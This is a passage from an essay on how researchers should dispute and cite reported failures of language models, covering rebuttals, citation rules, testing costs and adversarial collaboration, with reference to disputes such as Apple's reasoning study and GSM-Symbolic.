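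A good rebuttal also lists the findings that still hold. For example, Ivanova and colleagues' reanalysis of *GSM-Symbolic* challenged some of the paper's findings but confirmed the one about irrelevant sentences. In the Apple dispute, the first version of Lawsen's rebuttal attributed the failures in general to the study's design, and Marcus dismissed all of it, including its correct point about impossible puzzles. If both sides had gone through the findings one at a time, they would have had much less to argue about.

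The burden of proof should shift when a safety argument relies on a claim that a model cannot do something. If a developer has released a model because it failed a test of a dangerous ability, a credible flaw in the test should reopen that decision at once, even if no one has shown that the model can do the harmful thing. In an ordinary scientific dispute, a suspected flaw can wait until someone has the time and money to test it. The developer should pay for the rerun, since it has the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and an outside critic usually does not. A critic who gets the model to do the harmful thing should report this to the developer and the regulator first, and leave the method out of any public paper.

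### Rules for citation

Before citing a failure, an author should check the latest version of the paper and look for tests of newer models. For example, the first version of the GPT-4 study gives the June model a far lower score on prime numbers than the revised version does. A FrontierMath score is ambiguous unless the author says which version of the benchmark it comes from.

It also helps to report a failure in the past tense, as in "GPT-4o failed this test in 2025", because a claim like "language models fail this test" may be false by the time anyone reads it. If nobody has repeated the test on newer models, the author should say so instead of assuming that they would still fail or that they would now pass.

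### Objections to the rules

These rules could put too much of the cost on academics with small budgets. If a model's output costs $10 per million tokens, an answer that uses all 64,000 tokens costs 64 cents. At that price, 25 attempts cost $16, and the 300 attempts needed to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to about 1% cost $192. Testing five models on four puzzles at ten sizes each would cost $3,200 with 25 attempts per combination and $38,400 with 300.

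The evidence should therefore match the claim. A team needs 300 attempts only if it wants to say that a model almost never succeeds; 25 are enough if it just reports what happened in them. To save money, a team making the stronger claim can repeat only the puzzle sizes on which that claim depends. Most of the other rules add little work or expense. Naming the model adds none, and testing a newer one can add little, as Bowman noted of models that ran with almost the same code as BERT.

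AI companies have a commercial interest in rebutting reports of failure, and more money to do so than academics have. This justifies requiring disclosure and open data, but not ignoring the evidence. OpenAI benefits from higher coding scores, but anyone can check whether a task's description mentions the function name that its tests require. Companies can also benefit from reports of failure, since a model that appears unable to do harm is easier to release without expensive safeguards. Academic critics have reputations to protect too, and Kirgis and colleagues sensibly addressed this by disclosing their leaders' public views and releasing the reviews.

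Critics could also keep changing the test until a model passes, so that no failure ever counted. The best protection is to state a claim's conditions. If a study says that a model fails without tools, a success with tools adds information but does not refute the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a related complaint by Carlini about InstaHide, a privacy method whose inventors had never defined "private," so nobody could show that it had failed. A claim that AI "cannot reason" has the same fault. Critics should also say before a rerun which result would change their minds.

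The rules on publishing outputs, reporting uncertainty and auditing the grader should apply equally to reports of success, because leaked questions and lenient graders can produce false successes. Bowman defends some asymmetry on the grounds that researchers usually repeat a success on the next generation of models but seldom go back to a failure. An outdated failure can therefore last longer in the literature. This is a reason to pay special attention to old models in reports of failure, but not to limit the other rules to those reports.

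### Joint experiments

Opponents can also run an experiment together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. They agree on the items, settings and scoring, and each side writes down its predictions before seeing the results.

The two sides in the Apple dispute could have started by testing Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. If the output limit caused the failures, raising it from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens should have improved accuracy. They could then have asked for ten moves at a time, starting each batch from a correct position. A model that makes one random slip every 370 moves on average would fail the whole puzzle about half the time but get about 97% of these batches right. A much lower score would have meant that occasional slips were not the main problem.

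Experiments cannot settle some disagreements, such as the one in the PNAS exchange, where the two teams differ over what counts as knowing grammar. A joint design would at least require them to state their definitions before the test. It would also take time, perhaps long enough for a new generation of models to appear, so it makes most sense when a safety decision or a large body of later research depends on the answer.

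Either side might also refuse to take part. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a lighter version, in which reviewers invite the criticized researchers to respond before a critique is published. Those researchers know details of the experiment that a critic may have missed, but they also have a reason to obstruct the critique, so someone else should make the final decision.
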